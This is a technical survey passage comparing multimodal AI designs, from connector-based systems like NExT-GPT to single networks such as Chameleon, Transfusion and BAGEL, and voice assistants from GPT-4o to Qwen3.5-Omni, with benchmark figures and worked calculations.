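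When generating a single output, CoDi performed close to the specialist models of its time. Its FID for text-to-image generation was 11.26, almost the same as that of Stable Diffusion, which supplied the weights for its image generator. It was slightly better than AudioLDM at generating sound and than BLIP-2 at captioning images (149.9 against 145.8 on CIDEr), but worse than the best model at captioning video (74.4 against 80.3).

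Wu and colleagues objected that CoDi cannot reason about its input or decide what to produce. It could draw a bicycle chain from a description, but someone would first have to work out what a cyclist needed and which outputs to request. NExT-GPT gained this ability by putting a language model between its input and output models, though this has its own drawback.

### When language is the hub

*MODUS* (Ye, An and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems such as NExT-GPT restrict exchange between two modalities when neither is text. Its example is turning a depth map, which records each point's distance from the camera, into a photograph. According to the paper, such a system in effect goes from depth to text to image. The text drops the fine spatial detail, so the photograph follows the depth map only loosely.

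The objection is not literally true of NExT-GPT, which passes hidden states rather than sentences, but training makes those hidden states behave much like a caption. One part of the loss pulls them toward the embedding of a caption, and if the match were perfect, Stable Diffusion would receive the same input as it would from the caption itself. The noise-removal loss could in principle train the connector to pass on more than that, but the input at that stage is also a caption, so there is no further detail to pass on. The later training on conversations again uses captions as the target for the output connectors. The objection therefore seems right in substance, even though Ye and colleagues argue the point without including NExT-GPT in their main comparison.

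An experiment on their own model, a single network for 15 modalities, suggests that language is only part of the cause. The model estimated depth from photographs using a vision encoder, which mainly captures what things are, a compressor, which is designed to let the picture be rebuilt, or both. The error was 15.1 with the vision encoder alone, 6.9 with the compressor alone and 6.5 with both. In one case the model still recognized a chair but got its shape wrong. NExT-GPT's encoder, ImageBind, also learned to match things by content, so some of the geometry may be lost before the input reaches the language model. If that is the main problem, a builder could keep the connectors and reduce it by adding a more detailed encoder and a direct path to the generator.

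### The case for connectors today

People usually defend connectors on the grounds that they take little computation to train. Li and colleagues trained their largest BLIP-2 in less than nine days on one machine with 16 processors. Connectors also let builders benefit from improvements in the models they connect. When Li and colleagues kept the smaller image encoder and replaced a language model of about 3 billion weights with one of similar size that had learned to follow instructions, the score on VQAv2 rose from 49.7 to 62.3. The connector must be retrained after each such change, because it has learned to fit one language model. Ye and colleagues themselves accept the argument for reuse, since they started from a finished model trained on about 5 trillion tokens and trained it on 65 billion more.

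The approach is still in use. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an account of vision-language models, presents BLIP-2's design as a reusable template. *JavisGPT* (2025) describes a system that generates video with matching sound, using learned queries to link a language model to a diffusion model. The paper criticizes NExT-GPT for forcing every request through a small, fixed set of signal tokens, which it blames for poor and repetitive output. This criticism overlooks the tokens' hidden states, which vary with the request, but the small set of tokens does limit how much information those states can carry.

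JavisGPT supplements its learned queries with guidance from a pretrained text encoder. Its developers found that the queries alone often made training unstable and weakened the model's ability to follow instructions. They wanted more text between modalities to help the output follow the request, whereas Ye and colleagues want less because text loses spatial detail. These aims can conflict when a user supplies both a depth map and a written instruction.

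## Chameleon and Transfusion: one network trained on mixed sequences

NExT-GPT keeps nearly all of its weights frozen during training. The opposite approach is to train one network on sequences that contain both text and pictures, so that the same weights process and generate both. Such a network needs no connector between a language model and an image generator.

Chameleon, which Meta published in May 2024, treats pictures like text. A language model picks each new token from a finite vocabulary, so a picture must first be converted into a sequence of tokens from a finite set. Gato did not need this step because it took pictures only as input.

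### Turning a picture into codes

An image tokenizer of this kind has an encoder, a codebook and a decoder. The encoder reduces each small square of the picture to a list of numbers, z. The codebook is a table of K lists of the same length, e₁ to e_K, which the tokenizer learns in training. The tokenizer finds the entry nearest to z,

k = argminⱼ ‖z − eⱼ‖²,

and keeps only its number, k, which is the token. To rebuild the picture, the decoder looks up the entry for every square and calculates pixels from them. Speech tokenizers can work on the same principle, with slices of sound in place of squares.

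Suppose each list has only two numbers and the codebook has four entries: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). A square that the encoder turns into (0.9, 0.2) is nearest to (1, 0), the third entry, so it becomes token 3. A slightly different square at (0.8, 0.1) also becomes token 3, so the decoder receives the same token for both.

Training adjusts all three parts so that the rebuilt pictures resemble the originals. It also pulls the encoder's lists toward the codebook entries, so that rounding loses less information. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training usually passes the gradient from the chosen entry back to z as if no rounding had taken place.

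Chameleon crops every picture to 512 by 512 pixels and turns it into 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey. *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024) gives the same resolution and codebook size. Each token covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, and a choice among 8,192 codes takes log₂ 8,192 = 13 bits. The whole picture therefore fits into

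1,024 × 13 = 13,312 bits,

or 1,664 bytes. The raw pixels, with 8 bits for each of three colors, take 512 × 512 × 24 = 6,291,456 bits, about 470 times as many.

Neighboring pixels tend to be similar, so much of the raw data is redundant and the loss of content is much smaller than this ratio suggests. The codes can also hold far more than a caption. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, six words hold at most 6 × 17.2 ≈ 103 bits. The 3 bits that identify the cyclist's sprocket would easily fit into the codes' 13,312 bits. But the tokenizer learns to make the whole picture look right, and it gives no priority to a few pixels of chain that someone may later ask about.

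The tokenizer is most likely to lose small, exact details such as lettering and faces. *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* notes that Meta doubled the share of pictures with faces when it trained Chameleon's tokenizer, which may have made the tokenizer somewhat worse at everything else. Builders can also keep more detail by using more codes or more tokens. The tokenizer in *Emu3.5* (2025), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has 131,072 codes, 16 times as many as Chameleon's, but this adds only 4 bits per token. Adding tokens can make a large difference. In *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion* (2024), going from 256 to 576 tokens per picture improved the FID of the rebuilt pictures from 2.43 to 0.99, but it also gives the network a longer sequence to read and write.

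### Why training became unstable

Chameleon is an early-fusion model, so its training mixed words and image codes from the first step. Both belong to one vocabulary, and the network predicts text and image tokens with the same weights and the same loss. According to the survey, this training diverged about a fifth of the way through unless Meta's researchers used a technique called QK-Norm. They also needed a second technique, z-loss. Each limits a quantity that can otherwise grow without bound.

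QK-Norm acts on attention, the mechanism by which each position in the sequence draws on earlier ones. The network computes a query vector q for the current position and a key vector k for each earlier position, all with d entries. The score q·k/√d determines how much the current position draws on the earlier one. If the queries and keys grow, the scores grow too, until almost all the attention goes to a single position. *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) reviews earlier work that links this to divergence during training. QK-Norm rescales every query and key before the multiplication. The usual normalization gives each vector length √d, so the score cannot exceed √d (about 11.3 for d = 128), apart from any scaling that the network learns.

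The z-loss acts on the output. For every token i in the vocabulary the network computes a score zᵢ, and the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Z, with Z = Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 102, 101 and 100. The usual loss is the same for both sets, so it doesn't stop the scores from drifting upward until the computer's limited precision blurs the differences between them. Chameleon's training adds a penalty of 10⁻⁵ × (ln Z)², where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the scores. The penalty is 0.00006 for the low scores and 0.105 for the high ones.

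The survey attributes the problems to very different kinds of tokens sharing one output, with no separate component to handle each modality. That is plausible, but both problems also occur in models with a single modality. For example, training of the image-only model in *Purrception* (2025) also diverged without a z-loss. Mixing modalities probably aggravates a weakness that large networks already have.

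The stability fixes make the model somewhat worse at predicting text. In *Transfusion*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained small models with 0.76 billion weights on Chameleon's recipe and measured their perplexity on web text. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. An ordinary language model scored 10.1. The stability fixes alone raised this to 11.0, and adding image tokens raised it to 11.8. The fixes were needed because training became unstable without them in preliminary runs.

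### What Chameleon scored, and what Meta released

Zhou and colleagues also list reported results for the version of Meta's Chameleon with 7 billion weights. It averaged 67.1% on a set of text tests, compared with 66.3% for Meta's text-only Llama 2 of the same size. According to a post reproduced in Tom's Guide's *Meta just dropped an open source GPT-4o style model*, Chameleon at launch outperformed Llama 2 on text and was the best model at captioning. But its lead on text was small, and it had trained on three times as much text as Llama 2 (6 trillion tokens against 2 trillion).

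Its pictures were much weaker. Chameleon's FID was 26.74, while OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had reached 10.39. On GenEval, which tests how accurately pictures match their prompts, Chameleon scored 0.39, slightly below an early version of Stable Diffusion (0.43).

In June 2024 Meta released versions of Chameleon with 7 billion and 34 billion weights for research use only (Meta, 2024). They accept text and pictures but return only text. Meta wrote that "risks remain" despite its safety work and that it was not releasing the image generation model for now. It named no particular risk, but its hope that researchers would design new "detection and mitigation strategies" suggests concern about the misuse of generated pictures.

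### Transfusion: two losses in one network

Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, kept the single network but dropped the codebook, so pictures are not rounded to a finite set of codes. Their encoder turns a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 lists of 8 numbers. The system groups these lists two by two into 256 patches and places the patches in the sequence between markers for the start and end of the picture. Skipping the rounding avoids additional loss, but Zhou and colleagues' claim that no information is lost is too strong, since the grid has 24 times fewer numbers than the picture.

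Without codes, the network cannot choose the next patch from a list, so it learns to generate pictures by diffusion, while it continues to predict the text one token at a time. The total loss is

L = L_text + λ L_diffusion,

where L_text is the average of −ln p over the text tokens, p being the probability the network gave to the right one, and L_diffusion is the same kind of loss as in CoDi, the squared error in the estimated noise. These two quantities have different scales, and λ sets how much the second counts. Zhou and colleagues used λ = 5 after preliminary experiments and left further tuning to later work.

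If the cyclist asks such a model for an illustrated answer, it writes text token by token until it produces the marker for the start of a picture. The program then appends 256 patches of pure noise, and the network removes the noise over 250 steps, taking all the earlier text into account. When the picture is finished, the program adds the end marker and the model goes back to writing text.

A text token can attend only to what came before it, but the patches of a picture can all attend to each other. In a model with 0.76 billion weights, letting the patches do this lowered the FID from 61.3 to 20.3 with no other change. The noise added to pictures in training makes captioning harder, because the model often sees only a badly degraded version of the picture. Limiting the noise whenever a picture came before its caption raised the CIDEr captioning score of the model with 7 billion weights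 from 33.7 to 35.2.

### The comparison with Chameleon's recipe

To compare the two designs, Zhou and colleagues trained both at five sizes, from 0.16 to 7 billion weights, on the same mixture of text and pictures. They trained their own Chameleon models, with a codebook of 16,384 entries, and the two designs' image encoders had the same architecture, training data and training compute. The largest models of each kind trained on 0.5 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of 6 operations per weight per token, this took 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (0.5 × 10¹²) = 2.1 × 10²² operations for each model. The last column of the table shows how much of that compute Transfusion needed to match the Chameleon result, estimated from trend lines through the different sizes.

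| Measure | Transfusion | Chameleon recipe | Compute to match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 7.72 | 8.41 | 49% |
| Accuracy on text tests | 61.5 | 59.1 | 60% |
| Captioning (CIDEr) | 27.2 | 18.0 | 22% |
| Image quality (FID, lower is better) | 16.8 | 29.6 | 3% |
| Match between image and prompt (CLIP) | 25.5 | 24.3 | 32% |

The figure for image quality, 2.9% before rounding, means about 34 times less compute, but the saving is only about threefold when measured by how well images match the prompt. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the codebook, because Transfusion's patches can attend to each other in both directions, which made a large difference to FID by itself. The result is strong evidence for Transfusion's design as a whole, but weaker evidence that rounding to codes held Chameleon back.

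The gain on text is more surprising, because both designs handle text the same way. Part of the gain comes from not needing the stability changes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that image codes may also compete with words for probability in the shared output, or that diffusion may need fewer of the network's weights, leaving more for text. They did not test either explanation.

The Transfusion paper also describes a model with 7.3 billion weights, trained on 2 trillion tokens, half text and half image patches. It scored 66.1% on the text tests, just below Chameleon, after training on a sixth as much text. Its FID of 6.78 and GenEval score of 0.63 were both far better than Chameleon's. Its GenEval score was also better than the 0.55 of SDXL, a dedicated image generator.

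### How much should the modalities share?

If text and pictures compete for the same weights, a builder can use separate weights for each. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes BAGEL, a ByteDance model that does this with two complete sets of weights, called experts. One expert processes text and the features that the model uses to interpret pictures, and the other processes the picture being generated. Both work on the same sequence, and at every layer each can use what the other has computed. The model has 14 billion weights, but each token passes through only 7 billion of them.

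Deng and colleagues tested this on a language model of 1.5 billion weights, comparing it with a version that shared all its weights and one that duplicated only part of each layer. All three needed the same amount of computation. Full separation gave the lowest loss, and the gap was clearest for generation. They concluded that interpreting and generating may pull the weights in different directions. But full separation gave the model about twice as many weights as sharing everything, which could account for part of the gain. The result also doesn't show whether learning to generate pictures improves a model's understanding of them.

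Deng and colleagues had the experts exchange information at every layer to avoid the bottleneck in systems like NExT-GPT, which pass a few embeddings to an outside image generator. In tests by Ye and colleagues, BAGEL scored 0.86 on GenEval and 53.2 on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images. Janus-Pro, an earlier unified model, scored 0.80 and 41.0.

Emu3.5 instead follows Chameleon in using one set of weights and one loss for everything, and it also uses QK-Norm. It has 34.1 billion weights and trained on about 13 trillion tokens. By the same rule of 6 operations per weight per token, that is roughly 30 times the compute of the largest Transfusion run. Most of the data came from about 63 million internet videos, which the developers turned into sequences of still frames and transcribed speech. They report that Emu3.5 matches Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Google's image model at the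 time, in image generation and editing, and beats it on tasks that mix text and pictures, though an automated system judged those tasks.

These results show that models predicting discrete image codes in sequence can produce competitive pictures at a large enough scale. This challenges Deng and colleagues' claim, made a few months earlier, that such models produce worse pictures than diffusion. But Emu3.5 also uses diffusion in two places. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes 4,096 codes, and producing them one at a time was too slow for practical use, so the developers adapted the finished model to fill in all the codes in parallel over several steps. This made it about 20 times faster per picture. They also offer a diffusion decoder that doubles the resolution and improves lettering and faces.

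### More modalities, and less data to join them

BAGEL handles text and ordinary pictures. Ye and colleagues extended it into MODUS, which handles 15 modalities, including depth maps, outlines, object positions and surface normals (the direction each surface faces). They needed pictures that each had every kind of annotation, so they made 29 million by running existing specialist models over captioned images. Training took 5,664 GPU-hours, or less than four days on 64 GPUs.

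At first the model often produced the wrong kind of picture, such as surface normals when prompted for depth. Every kind of picture starts from the same random noise, and the first few diffusion steps determine which kind emerges. The usual training schedule includes little training on those steps. When Ye and colleagues trained a version with eight modalities on all steps equally, its depth estimation error fell from 21.9 to 8.4.

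MODUS can also work in stages, like a pipeline inside one network. For example, it can turn a photograph into an outline and then use the outline to estimate surface normals. The photograph stays in the sequence, so the second stage can use both. The outline reduced the error only slightly, from 20.02 without an intermediate stage to 19.87. Using a depth map instead made no real difference (20.06), and using a general description of the picture's content made the result worse (20.71).

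Ye and colleagues could create complete sets of annotations because each annotation can be computed from a picture. The real sound of a scene cannot be computed this way, and recordings with both pictures and text are scarce. *Modaliff* (Kieu, Do and colleagues, October 2026) presented a diffusion model for text, images and audio that trains only on pairs: 800,000 of images and text, 184,000 of images and audio, and 92,000 of audio and text. The model receives one member of a pair intact and the other with noise added, and learns to restore the noisy one. Labels on each token indicate its modality, whether it belongs to the prompt or the output, and how much noise it contains.

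If a user supplies two prompts, such as a photograph and a sound, Modaliff combines what it learned from each kind of pair. Let ε₀ be its estimate of the noise without any prompt and εⱼ its estimate with prompt j. The combined estimate is

ε = ε₀ + Σⱼ wⱼ(εⱼ − ε₀),

where each weight wⱼ controls how much prompt j counts. Adding the effects in this way assumes that the prompts do not interact. For cases where they do, Kieu and colleagues had a language model merge the captions of two items into one description and trained the model further on the result.

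Kieu and colleagues claim that Modaliff has the best fidelity among any-to-any models on most tasks, with six to eight times fewer parameters than CoDi and a similar model called OmniFlow, and about 5% of OmniFlow's training data. The network they trained has 558 million weights, but it depends on frozen encoders and decoders, including a language model of 1.7 billion weights that writes the text. In this respect Modaliff resembles systems with trained connectors more than it resembles Chameleon. Kieu and colleagues say that their method preserves the structure of each modality, but it represents each picture as a single list of 768 numbers, which is unlikely to hold the picture's exact layout.

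*MUNITE* (Yeo and Sung, 2026) reduces the need for complete data in another way. It trains a model on a mixture of complete and incomplete examples. When an example lacks a modality, the model makes a prediction from all the modalities present, and this prediction becomes the target for a second prediction made from fewer modalities.

### What a single network requires

A single network usually needs a great deal of paired data, while a system linked by text needs none. Modaliff's million or so pairs are unusually few. BAGEL's datasets contain about 5.1 trillion tokens, of which 2.6 trillion come from captioned pictures for learning to generate, and 1.6 trillion from videos and documents that mix text with pictures. The order within each example also matters, because a network learns to draw from a description only if the description comes first, and to describe a picture only if the picture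 comes first. Zhou and colleagues put the caption first 80% of the time because they expected generation to need more data.

The builder also has to balance the modalities. In Chameleon's format, a picture with a 20-token caption contributes 1,024 image tokens, so 98% of the predictions are of image tokens. If all tokens count equally, a dataset of such pairs would teach the network very little about language. Zhou and colleagues controlled the balance by using equal numbers of text tokens and image patches, in addition to setting λ. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, the Chameleon team warned that a poor balance can teach a network to generate typical pictures with little regard for the prompt. A linked system without joint training doesn't need this balancing, because each model has its own loss.

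Builders usually train the tokenizer first and then freeze it. In Emu3.5, each of the 131,072 image codes has a list of 5,120 weights on the input side and another on the output side, for a total of about 1.3 billion weights (131,072 × 5,120 × 2). With a new tokenizer, code 500 would stand for something else, so these weights and everything the network had learned to do with them would be wrong. A tokenizer's weaknesses therefore stay with the model, and they spread to other models that use the same tokenizer. The recent open model described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), for example, uses Emu3.5's image tokenizer.

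Other changes also require retraining. In HuggingGPT or NExT-GPT, a builder can swap one model and retrain at most the connectors, but adding an ability to a single network changes weights that its existing abilities use. The builder can start from a finished model, as Ye and colleagues did when they built MODUS from BAGEL. But MODUS scored lower than BAGEL on tasks that BAGEL could already do, with 51.1 instead of 53.2 on MMMU and 0.81 instead of 0.86 on GenEval. The builder therefore has to retest all of the model's abilities, not just the new ones.

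## Voice assistants: from three linked models to Qwen3.5-Omni

ChatGPT's first voice mode was a pipeline of three models. The first transcribed the user's speech, the second (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) read the transcript and wrote a reply, and the third turned the reply into speech. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) reports average delays of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4.

Each model had to wait for the one before it, so their delays added up. The system also had to determine when the user had finished speaking. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that earlier voice systems left this to a small model called a turn detector. If it guessed too early, the assistant cut the user off, and if it guessed too late, the reply felt slow.

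The transcript also contained only words, so GPT-4 received no information about tone of voice, background noise or whether several people were talking. If the cyclist got the chain back on, turned the pedals next to the phone and asked, "What's that clicking?", GPT-4 would receive the question without the sound. It also could not laugh, sing or express emotion in reply.

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, defines a measure of this loss. Let A be the recording, T its transcript and Y the right answer. The "acoustic surplus" is

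ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y),

which is how much more the recording reveals about the answer than the transcript does. It cannot be negative, by the same inequality that limits captions. If the click has four equally likely causes and each sounds different, the recording provides log₂ 4 = 2 bits about the answer and the transcript provides none, so the surplus is 2 bits. If the cyclist asks how often to oil a chain, the surplus is close to zero and a pipeline loses almost nothing.

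### GPT-4o and the user's own voice

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, as a single network trained end to end on text, images and audio. It answered speech in 232 milliseconds at best and 320 on average, about one-seventeenth of the average wait with GPT-4 in the pipeline. Removing the separate speech models may explain only part of this speedup, since GPT-4o was also much faster than GPT-4 Turbo at ordinary text. OpenAI has published little about the network's design, so outsiders cannot easily check its claim that one network processes everything.

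At first OpenAI released only text and image input and text output, because it still had safety and engineering work to do on audio. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) describes a hazard of the new design. In rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally replied in a voice like the user's. In one example reported by the news site The Decoder, it shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice similar to the user's.

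The speech model in the old pipeline received only text, so it could not copy the user's voice. GPT-4o's input includes the sound of that voice. A network trained to continue sequences of sound could produce the user's next words instead of the assistant's, which is probably why GPT-4o imitated the user's voice.

OpenAI responded by training the model on examples in which the reply uses one of several preset voices, created with voice actors. It also built a separate classifier that checks the voice during generation and blocks the output if the speaker does not match the chosen preset. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, meaning that 4% and 5% of its alarms were false. False alarms probably make up a larger share in ordinary use, where real deviations are rare. OpenAI acknowledges that the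 system disconnects more non-English conversations than necessary.

The product therefore still consisted of several linked models, even if one network produced the replies. OpenAI also transcribed both sides of the conversation so that its existing text classifier could check them.

### How Qwen3.5-Omni produces speech

Alibaba's Qwen Team has published far more detail about its voice models. The series began with Qwen2.5-Omni in March 2025, followed by Qwen3-Omni that September and Qwen3.5-Omni in April 2026. The latest model comes in a large version, Plus, and a smaller one, Flash. All three generations use one network, the Thinker, to write text and another, the Talker, to produce speech tokens.

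Suppose the cyclist films the turning pedals and asks about the click. Encoders convert the picture and sound into embeddings for the Thinker, a language model that Qwen Team built from the already trained Qwen3.5. The Thinker generates the answer as text. As the text appears, the Talker uses it, along with the earlier conversation and the features of the sound and picture, to produce speech tokens. A small network converts these tokens into a waveform. Qwen3.5-Omni still can't give the cyclist a drawing because it outputs only text and speech.

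The speech tokens come from several codebooks, and each after the first reduces the rounding error left by the previous one. In the earlier image tokenizer example, a square at (0.9, 0.2) became the codebook entry (1, 0), leaving an error of (−0.1, 0.2). If a second codebook contains the entry (−0.1, 0.1), the two entries add up to (0.9, 0.1), which is much closer to the original.

Qwen3.5-Omni takes this format from its predecessor, Qwen3-Omni. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the Talker's main network chooses the first code for each 80-millisecond slice of speech, and a small module adds the others. The renderer needs only the current and earlier slices, so it can play the first slice immediately. Qwen2.5-Omni's renderer had to wait for a block of later tokens.

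Text and speech also have to stay in step. A long number may take only a few text tokens but several seconds to say, and languages differ in how much speech corresponds to one text token. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* links this mismatch to skipped words, wrong pronunciations and ambiguous readings of numbers. To reduce such errors, Qwen3.5-Omni puts text and speech tokens in one sequence and follows a rule called ARIA (Adaptive Rate Interleave Alignment). Let t and s be the numbers of text and speech tokens up to any point, and T and S the totals for the whole utterance. The rule is that at every point

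s / t ≤ S / T.

In a reply with 4 text tokens and 12 speech tokens, S/T = 3. The sequence can contain up to 3 speech tokens after the first text token, and up to 6 in total after the second. A fourth speech token before the second text token would break the rule, because 4/1 is more than 3. The rule doesn't limit how far text can run ahead of speech.

Each utterance has its own ratio, so the ratio adapts to the language, unlike a fixed one. However, S is known only once the speech is complete. In training, Qwen Team can apply the rule exactly because the recordings are finished, and the Talker presumably learns from them how to pace new replies.

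The error rate for English speech, measured by transcribing the output, was 2.33% for Qwen2.5-Omni, 1.39% for Qwen3-Omni and 1.26% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. The last improvement is small, and ARIA may account for only part of it, since Plus is also much larger than Qwen3-Omni.

Qwen3.5-Omni can also copy a voice from a sample the user supplies. Qwen Team presents this as a feature and reports how closely the copies match the original voices, while OpenAI treated imitation of a user's voice as a fault to block.

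### Matching sound to picture

To find the cause of the click, the model has to match the sound to the positions of the pedals and chain at that moment. Separate encoders process the sound and the picture, so the sequence has to indicate which parts of each belong to the same moment.

Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes how the first model did this with position numbers. Each image token had a number for its row, one for its column and one for its time. The time number increased by one every 40 milliseconds, and sound used the same scale. The model also divided a video into two-second pieces and put the image tokens of each piece before its sound tokens. Qwen3-Omni used steps of 80 milliseconds and no longer needed the fixed pieces.

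In long videos, the time numbers become large and widely spaced. At one frame per second and 80 milliseconds per step, they increase by an average of 12.5 per frame and reach 45,000 after an hour. Qwen Team found that this made it harder for the model to relate distant parts of a video, and that training required many examples at different frame rates.

Qwen3.5-Omni therefore also represents time as text. A short timestamp in seconds comes before each group of video tokens, and others appear at random intervals in the audio. If the click comes just after the three-second mark, the model can find the frames with the same time. The timestamps make the sequence slightly longer.

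The audio encoder produces 6.25 tokens per second, so ten hours of sound become

6.25 × 36,000 = 225,000 tokens.

The model's context, the longest sequence it can process, is 262,144 tokens (256k). The recording leaves about 37,000 of these for timestamps, the question and the answer. At Qwen3-Omni's rate of 12.5 tokens per second, the same recording would need 450,000 tokens and not fit.

Video takes up much more space than sound. Qwen Team gives a limit of about 400 seconds of video at one frame per second. That works out to at most about 650 tokens per frame, roughly 100 times as many as a second of sound. These figures measure how much input the model can accept, not how reliably it can find a single remark in a ten-hour recording.

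### How long the user waits

Qwen Team reports the theoretical delay before the first playable piece of speech. With one conversation at a time, this is 435 milliseconds for Plus with audio input and 651 with video. For Flash it is 235 and 426. The delay grows when several conversations share the same system:

| Model and input | 1 conversation | 4 conversations | 8 conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
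| Flash, audio | 235 ms | 298 ms | 352 ms |
| Flash, video | 426 ms | 891 ms | 1,625 ms |
| Plus, audio | 435 ms | 619 ms | 955 ms |
| Plus, video | 651 ms | 1,515 ms | 1,980 ms |

Under load, the delay before speech starts more than doubles for Plus with audio and nearly quadruples for Flash with video, although Qwen Team describes it as stable. The claim holds better once speech has started. Even with eight conversations at once, Plus generates each second of speech in about a third of a second, so playback should not stall.

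These figures also come from Qwen Team's own servers, so they are not directly comparable with the 320 milliseconds that OpenAI reported for GPT-4o.

### One model or two?

In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Talker received both the Thinker's words and its hidden states. Qwen Team included the hidden states because speech has to begin before the sentence is complete, and they contain information about the tone of what is coming. But hidden states mainly represent meaning, so words that sound quite different can have similar ones, and the Talker needs the actual words to know what to pronounce.

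Qwen3-Omni stopped passing the Thinker's hidden states for text to the Talker. Qwen Team argued that text tokens and their embeddings contain effectively the same information. The change lets other programs act on the text before the Talker speaks it, so a safety filter can remove a sentence or a search tool can supply a fact. The Talker still receives audio and visual features from the Thinker, which help it, for example, to preserve a speaker's tone in a translation.

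Suppose the Thinker gives the cyclist the wrong tightening force for a bolt. A program could look up the right number and replace it, and the Talker would turn the corrected text into speech. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Talker would also receive the Thinker's hidden states, which would still reflect the old number and conflict with the corrected text.

The argument that nothing is lost is only partly convincing. It is true of a token's initial embedding, which comes from a table, but hidden states also depend on context. Qwen Team had itself argued that hidden states help the Talker anticipate tone. The audio and visual features may replace some of this information, but probably not all of it.

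Qwen Team still calls Qwen3-Omni a single model because the team can train its parts together, the same criterion Yin and colleagues use. But words now pass from one part to the next much as they did in ChatGPT's first voice mode. Unlike that system, Qwen3-Omni has a second connection that carries audio and visual features. A filter on the text can therefore control which words the Talker receives, but not its tone of voice.

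Qwen3.5-Omni keeps this arrangement. A filter can also add to the delay, since it may need a whole sentence to check the first word. The Plus model generates each text token after the first in 17.4 milliseconds, so waiting for a 20-token sentence would add about 331 milliseconds (19 × 17.4) to a delay of 435 milliseconds.

### Where pipelines still compete

Billa compared four speech models, which take in audio and return text, with pipelines in which Whisper transcribes the audio for a language model. For three of the speech models, Billa built a pipeline around the same language model that the speech model contains, which separates the effect of direct access to the audio from the effect of the language model's quality.

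One of these models, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its pipeline. When both sorted a news item into the wrong category, out of four, they gave the same wrong category 96% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Billa also found the words of the transcript in the hidden states of speech models and showed that the models needed this text information to answer. So a network that receives sound directly may still work largely from a transcript. Qwen2-Audio, an older Qwen model, gave the same answers as its pipeline less often but was no more accurate.

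The table shows the percentage of correct answers on clean audio. The table's pipeline uses Qwen2.5-7B and the other systems contain different language models, which may explain some of the gaps between their scores.

| Task | Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4-Multimodal | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News topic | 85.0 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 83.6 |
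| Sentiment | 88.5 | 85.3 | 82.2 | 82.0 | 89.7 |
| Common sense | 79.3 | 70.5 | 62.8 | 61.1 | 80.2 |
| Emotion | 51.8 | 39.8 | 43.6 | 30.2 | 51.9 |
| Sarcasm | 60.0 | 57.7 | 52.8 | 61.0 | 68.1 |

Tone should help most in detecting emotion and sarcasm, yet only Gemini clearly beat the pipeline at sarcasm, and no system clearly beat it at emotion. Gemini also lost its lead on sentiment when Billa added background chatter as loud as the speaker. Its score fell by 10.2 points and the pipeline's by 2.6, which took Gemini from 2 points ahead to 5.6 behind. Newer speech models may do better, and the test did not cover delay or the quality of spoken replies.

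*Conversation Coach* (2026) describes a system for practicing difficult workplace conversations and compares two ways of building it: Amazon's speech-to-speech model Nova Sonic 2 and a pipeline built around Claude Sonnet 4.5. The slowest 1% of replies took at least 2.8 seconds with Nova Sonic 2 and at least 7.6 seconds with the pipeline. But all four language models used as judges rated the pipeline as more authentic and better at staying in its role. The developers note that this could be due to Claude's own ability rather than the pipeline design.

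Pipelines also remain competitive in speech translation, which *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) attributes to the strength of their individual components. A speech model, by contrast, can lose some of its language model's ability when a question is spoken. Qwen Team found that Qwen3.5-Omni initially gave much worse answers to spoken questions than to written ones. To narrow the gap, they had the model answer the written version of each question and then trained it to give the same answer to the spoken version.

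In customer service, neither design is reliable yet. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice agents, including pipelines and speech-to-speech models, on 213 scenarios such as rebooking a flight. To pass on accuracy, an agent had to make exactly the right changes in a database, follow its instructions and say details such as confirmation codes correctly. To pass on experience, it had to reply at the right time, keep the conversation moving and be brief. No agent had pass rates above 50% for both accuracy and experience.

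### GPT-Live: two models again

Speech-to-speech models can also become slow when they reason. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a May 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 has a delay of 1.12 seconds with minimal reasoning and 2.33 seconds with high reasoning. The longer delay is close to the average for the old pipeline with GPT-3.5.

OpenAI's latest design again divides the work between models. *Introducing GPT-Live* (July 2026) describes a voice model that processes incoming sound while it speaks, so it needs no turn detector. The model passes harder questions to GPT-5.5 and can keep talking until the answer arrives. Uberti and Malkani explain that, to save time, the system loads the conversation into GPT-5.5 before the first such request. OpenAI can replace GPT-5.5 with a newer model, much as HuggingGPT's builders can replace a specialist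 model.

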